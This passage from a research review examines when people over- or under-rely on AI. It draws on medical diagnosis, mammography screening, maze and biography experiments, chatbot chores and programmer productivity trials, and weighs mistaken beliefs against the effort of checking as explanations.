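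The researchers then showed some participants a short description of how the doctor or the algorithm reaches a diagnosis. Participants who didn't see a description were less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor. The descriptions eliminated this difference in one experiment and roughly halved it in another. In a field test with Google adverts for a skin cancer app, 6.4% of views led to a click when the advert briefly explained how the algorithm worked, compared with 3.3% when it didn't.

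Cadario and colleagues conclude that people avoid medical AI partly because they wrongly think they understand doctors. But the descriptions in their study worked mainly by making the algorithm seem easier to understand, not by showing people that they knew less about doctors than they thought. Researchers could test the illusion itself by asking a random half of patients to explain what a doctor does, then checking whether this makes them more willing to use the algorithm.

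Patients can also be wrong about how well they understand a doctor without being wrong about how accurate the doctor is. Suppose a patient knows that a dermatologist detects 80% of skin cancers and an app detects 85%, with equally few false alarms. The patient might still choose the dermatologist because they wrongly think they know what a dermatologist looks for. Repeating the two figures would not correct that belief or change their choice.

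The illusion leads people to misjudge performance only if they assume that a doctor whose method makes sense to them is probably right. Some patients may assume this, while others may want a decision they can follow or question. Neither team's main experiments distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could do so by telling all participants how accurate the doctor and the algorithm are before changing how well participants think they understand them.

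### Breast screening in Sweden

Hospitals can also use AI in ways that depend less on how individual radiologists or patients judge it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard procedure or an AI-supported one. The AI gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them to examine.

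Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a clear result. The AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

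The rise in detection is convincing, but it doesn't mean that the AI prevented an equal number of missed cancers. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93. Combined with the detection rates, these numbers imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, a difference of roughly 80, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening. The difference in interval cancers could also be due to chance, since the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it.

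As in the best arrangement for fact-checking, the AI's score determined how much human attention each case received, so radiologists didn't have to work out when a second opinion was worthwhile. Unlike in the fact-checking arrangement, at least one radiologist still read every scan and could overrule the AI. The researchers tested the risk scores and the marks together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed, or whether the radiologists gave the marks the right weight.

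## Mazes, everyday chores and programming: effort as a rival explanation

People may accept an AI's answer unchecked to avoid work, not because of a mistaken belief. Some of the experiments so far kept effort from influencing the choice, but most everyday uses of AI save people work, or seem to. If hard tasks take more work, reliance on AI will change with difficulty even among people who know exactly how well they and the AI perform.

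### When checking is worth the effort

The basic decision rule compares only the AI's chance of success, A, with the human's, H. To include effort, let V be how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, D the effort of doing the task, and K the effort of checking the AI's answer, all in money. Let C be the chance of ending up with the right answer after checking. Someone with a task to do then has three options:

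| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Do it alone | V × H − D |
| Accept the AI's answer unchecked | V × A |
| Check the AI's answer | V × C − K |

Checking beats accepting when V × (C − A) > K.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a right answer is worth 10 cents, and someone who checks always ends up with the right answer. Checking raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, which is worth an average of 2 cents per problem. If the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 1 cent on a small problem and 5 cents on a large one, this person will check the small problem and accept the AI's answer to the large one. They will accept more of the AI's mistakes on large problems, even though they know how accurate the AI is and how accurate they would be if they checked.

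This account makes two further predictions. If an aid cuts the effort of checking to 1 cent, the person will check the large problem too, but won't change what they do with the small one. They will also check the large problem if the value of a right answer rises to 50 cents, because checking then gains 10 cents.

On hard tasks, people who overrate human performance will use the AI too little, while people who want to avoid effort will accept too many of its mistakes. If both happen at once, the effects may partly cancel out. Effort could also help explain why people relied more on advice when they estimated the size of larger crowds, since larger crowds take longer to count.

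### Mazes with a marked path

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits they could reach from the start of a maze that measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Participants weren't told this figure, but they practised with the AI first and saw which of its suggestions were right.

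The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted. In the first experiment, with 340 people, overreliance increased from small to medium to large mazes. Half of the participants also saw the AI's path marked on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The marked path reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones.

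Marking the path helped only because it made checking easy. When the AI instead described its path in words, such as "left, up, right", participants accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

One experiment also measured how much people valued explanations of the AI's suggestions. Its 76 participants chose between solving mazes with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving them with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The explanation was either a marked path or written directions. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a marked path in medium mazes than in small ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a marked path than for written directions.

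The best evidence for the effort account comes from an experiment that changed only the reward. Each of 114 people solved some large mazes for 1 cent per right answer and others for 50 cents, and they accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when the reward was higher. The basic decision rule predicts no change, because the reward doesn't affect whether the person or the AI is more accurate. The effort account does predict one, because a higher reward makes checking the AI more worthwhile. If an AI is wrong one time in five, catching all its mistakes is worth an average of 0.2 cents per maze at the lower reward and 10 cents at the higher one.

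The rise in overreliance with maze size is weaker evidence, because larger mazes were also harder to solve correctly. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept only small mazes that all six testers had solved, and only medium and large ones that at least one tester had got wrong. In earlier trials, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time across all sizes. If they solved nearly all the small mazes, they may have done worse than the AI on the largest. Accepting its suggestions on those mazes would then have been right under the basic rule, even though some were wrong. The researchers didn't measure how well participants thought they or other people could solve the mazes, so beliefs may explain part of the rise.

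### What an explanation lets people check

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) later found the opposite pattern. In the experiment, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced its suggestion. The highlights reduced agreement with the AI's mistakes on easy biographies but not on hard ones.

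Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. About 92% chose the same profession for the easiest biography, and about 47% did for the hardest. This measure differs slightly from human difficulty as defined earlier, because most people could agree on a wrong answer.

The two kinds of highlight let people check different things. Anyone who sees a marked path cross a wall knows that the AI is wrong, even if they couldn't have solved the maze themselves. Highlighted words show why the AI chose a profession, but not whether it chose correctly. For example, if a biography describes someone who operates on patients and teaches at a medical school, a highlight on "university" explains why the AI suggested "professor", but doesn't help a reader who can't decide between professor and surgeon.

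The condition for checking, V × (C − A) > K, fits both results. Marking the path greatly reduces K in a large maze, but in a small maze K is already small. On a hard biography, checking hardly improves the reader's chance of being right, so C − A is close to zero or negative, and reducing K doesn't help. On an easy biography, the reader can recognise the right answer, and the highlights may draw attention to a mistake they would have missed.

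The evidence that highlights work differently on easy and hard biographies is fairly weak. The difference was statistically significant for how often people agreed with the AI's mistakes (p = 0.039) but not for how often they chose the right profession (p = 0.118). When the researchers grouped the biographies by difficulty and compared the answers in each group with those people gave without the AI, the highlights made no significant difference in any group.

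With or without highlights, people agreed with more of the AI's mistakes on hard biographies. Zhang and colleagues argue that hard biographies take more judgement than easy ones but no more effort, so effort can't easily explain this increase. But part of the increase may not be reliance, because people sometimes choose the same wrong answer as the AI without its influence, especially when they disagree with one another. If the AI's answer wasn't the most popular one, at most 8% of people could have chosen it unaided on the easiest biography, compared with up to 47% on the hardest.

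Reliance can also rise with difficulty when trust does not. In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) analysed how 392 people searched a map of 2,000 social media posts for signs of an epidemic. About 36% of the posts mentioned illness in the easy version and about 9% in the hard version. People who had an AI to suggest posts used its suggestions 57% of the time on the hard version and 50% on the easy one, even though the AI was less accurate on the hard version and they trusted it slightly less.

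Effort explains this well. Someone opening posts at random would need to read about 11 to find a relevant one in the hard version but only about three in the easy one, while reading a suggested post took the same effort in both. Reading a post was quick, so it also makes sense that showing the AI's confidence or its most important keyword made no clear difference to how often people used its suggestions.

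Ha and colleagues say people overrelied on the AI in the hard version, where 3% of the suggestions they accepted were irrelevant, compared with 1.5% in the easy one. But the AI made more irrelevant suggestions in the hard version, so people would have accepted more of them even if they were equally careful. Using a less accurate AI more often can also be sensible when searching without it is much slower.

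### Using AI for simple chores

The effort account can explain why people overuse AI on hard tasks, but they also use it for tasks that take almost no effort. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied this with 2,691 American adults and 12 pairs of chores. One easy chore was to add 27 and 56, and its harder version was to add seven numbers. Another chore was to name one Olympic medallist, or five in the harder version. Even the harder chores took less than five minutes.

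In the first of three studies, 498 people each did four chores and could use a chatbot below the answer box. Another 600 people only said whether they would prefer to do each chore alone or with AI.

| Chores | Said they would prefer to use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 38% |
| Harder | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

Hardly anyone said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those who did this chore used it. About 21% used it to work out which day is two days after Monday.

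Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But the 600 people said only what they would prefer in general, while the 498 who did the chores had a chatbot available. Sending a single message counted as using AI, and some people sent one only out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had. So the gap between the two groups shows that stated preferences predict behaviour poorly, but it doesn't necessarily show that people misjudge their own habits.

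Those who used AI in this study weren't clearly faster than those who worked alone, and they reported slightly more effort. But people may have chosen AI for the chores they found hardest. The second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,001 people to work alone or with AI. It compared their results with the predictions of the earlier 600 participants.

| | Alone, predicted | Alone, actual | With AI, predicted | With AI, actual |
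|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 99 seconds | 94 seconds | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 2.66 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People expected AI to save 56 seconds, but it saved about 8, a saving small enough to be due to chance. On easy chores, people with AI took 70 seconds, compared with 60 for those without it. Just writing the message to the chatbot took an average of 49 seconds across all the chores, although 41% of messages were copied from the instructions.

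AI reduced reported effort by 0.62 points, less than the 0.90 people had expected, and made 17 of the 24 chores feel easier. It may therefore be reasonable for some people to use AI on an easy chore, accepting a few extra seconds to avoid thinking. But people who use it on an easy chore to save time are overusing it, and many gave that reason when asked in the third study to explain their choices.

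People can overuse AI in this way without misjudging their own accuracy or the AI's. Someone can know that both they and the AI can add 27 and 56, and still open the chatbot because they expect it to be faster. Before comparing times, the researchers discarded wrong and poor answers, which made up only 5% of answers from people working alone and 2% from people with AI. Yu and colleagues didn't ask people how accurate they expected themselves or the AI to be, so some may have used it because they doubted themselves. But nearly all the answers were good with or without AI, so accuracy gave people little reason to prefer either.

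Participants judged their own speed well but were far too optimistic about the AI's. Their one mistake about themselves was to overestimate how much effort they would need to work alone. They predicted their effort with AI accurately. So people can turn to AI because they overestimate the effort of doing a task themselves, even when they know they would get the right answer. The overestimate was about 0.3 points on both easy and harder chores, unlike the hard-easy effect, which changes direction with difficulty.

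Using AI didn't correct these beliefs. In the third study, 592 people first did two chores with AI, two chores alone, or no chores. They then did two easy chores and could use AI if they wanted. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these chores, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Those who had started alone used AI about as often as those who had done no chores, so using AI seems to have increased further use, perhaps just out of habit. Each person did each chore only once, so nobody could compare their times on the same chore with and without AI.

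### Programmers who felt faster

Professionals can make the same mistake about time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed 16 experienced programmers working on large software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks that they would have done anyway.

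| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to take 76 minutes with AI and afterward thought they had taken 80, but they actually took 119. The true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

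The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long the tasks took, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they were wrong about how AI would change those times. As with the chores, they never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct comparison to learn from.

Part of the lost time went to checking the AI's work. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, where they needed the least help. Some said that working with AI took less effort. The researchers considered whether people were giving up speed for ease, but found the evidence unclear. Wanting to save effort might explain why programmers kept using a tool that slowed them down, but not why they thought it had made them faster.

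Newer tools have probably reversed the slowdown. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. When AI was allowed, the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time (plausible range 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits needed 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no change, so neither result clearly shows that AI affected the time needed.

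Becker and colleagues think the true savings are larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, probably the ones where it would have helped most. One programmer didn't finish any of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put people off. Some programmers now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task takes.

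Other evidence also points to large savings, but it is less reliable than a trial. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the tasks that seven METR staff did with a coding agent in January 2026. By these estimates, the agent made the work 1.5 to 13 times as fast. Epoch AI, a research group, used similar estimates for 41 programmers who build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of their working days, they produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% of days a year earlier. But Epoch AI treats these figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI people would have built less or worked differently.

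The gains that programmers report from AI have risen too. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest figures, perhaps because they knew how far the programmers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

Checking still limits what teams gain. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) used records from 718 firms and found that coding agents raised programmers' productivity more than the firms' output. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed changes. Colleagues often do these reviews, so a programmer who hands work to an agent may save their own effort but add to someone else's. The programmer could then use the agent more than is good for the firm, even if they judge correctly how well it works.

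### Separating beliefs about people from effort

Just telling people how hard a task is wouldn't separate the two explanations. Someone who learns that 79% of people fail a question may choose the AI because they expect humans to do worse on it than they had thought, or because they expect the question to take a lot of work. They may also conclude that the AI will struggle with it.

A better experiment would have participants choose whether an AI or another person will answer a question for them. Participants do no work either way, and the researchers can tell everyone how accurate the AI is. They then tell a random half how often people get such questions right. Since most choices are yes or no, the AI's accuracy has to lie between people's real accuracy and what participants believe it to be. The beliefs about people in this example are close to those in the school mathematics experiment:

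| Questions | People, believed | People, true | AI, disclosed | Better choice by these beliefs | Truly better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% | 95% | 90% | AI | Person |
| Hard | 30% | 21% | 25% | Person | AI |

If beliefs about people affect reliance, participants who are told the true figures for human performance should choose the AI less often for easy questions and more often for hard ones. Saving effort can't explain this result, because those who are told the figures and those who are not have equally little to do. If the information changes participants' beliefs but not their choices, they must be choosing for some other reason, such as a general preference for people or for machines.

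A second experiment could measure the role of effort by letting participants choose between the AI's answer and their own. The researchers would tell a random half beforehand that they must work through every question, whichever answer counts. If the other half choose the AI more often, the difference shows how much they rely on it to avoid work. Participants should choose before they see the AI's answer, so that they can't save or spend effort by checking it.

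In both experiments, the researchers would also need to ask participants, before they choose, how accurate they think people and the AI are. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell a participant who ignored the new figures from one who believed them but didn't care. The questions could prompt a comparison participants wouldn't normally make, so the researchers should leave them out for some participants and check whether those participants choose differently.
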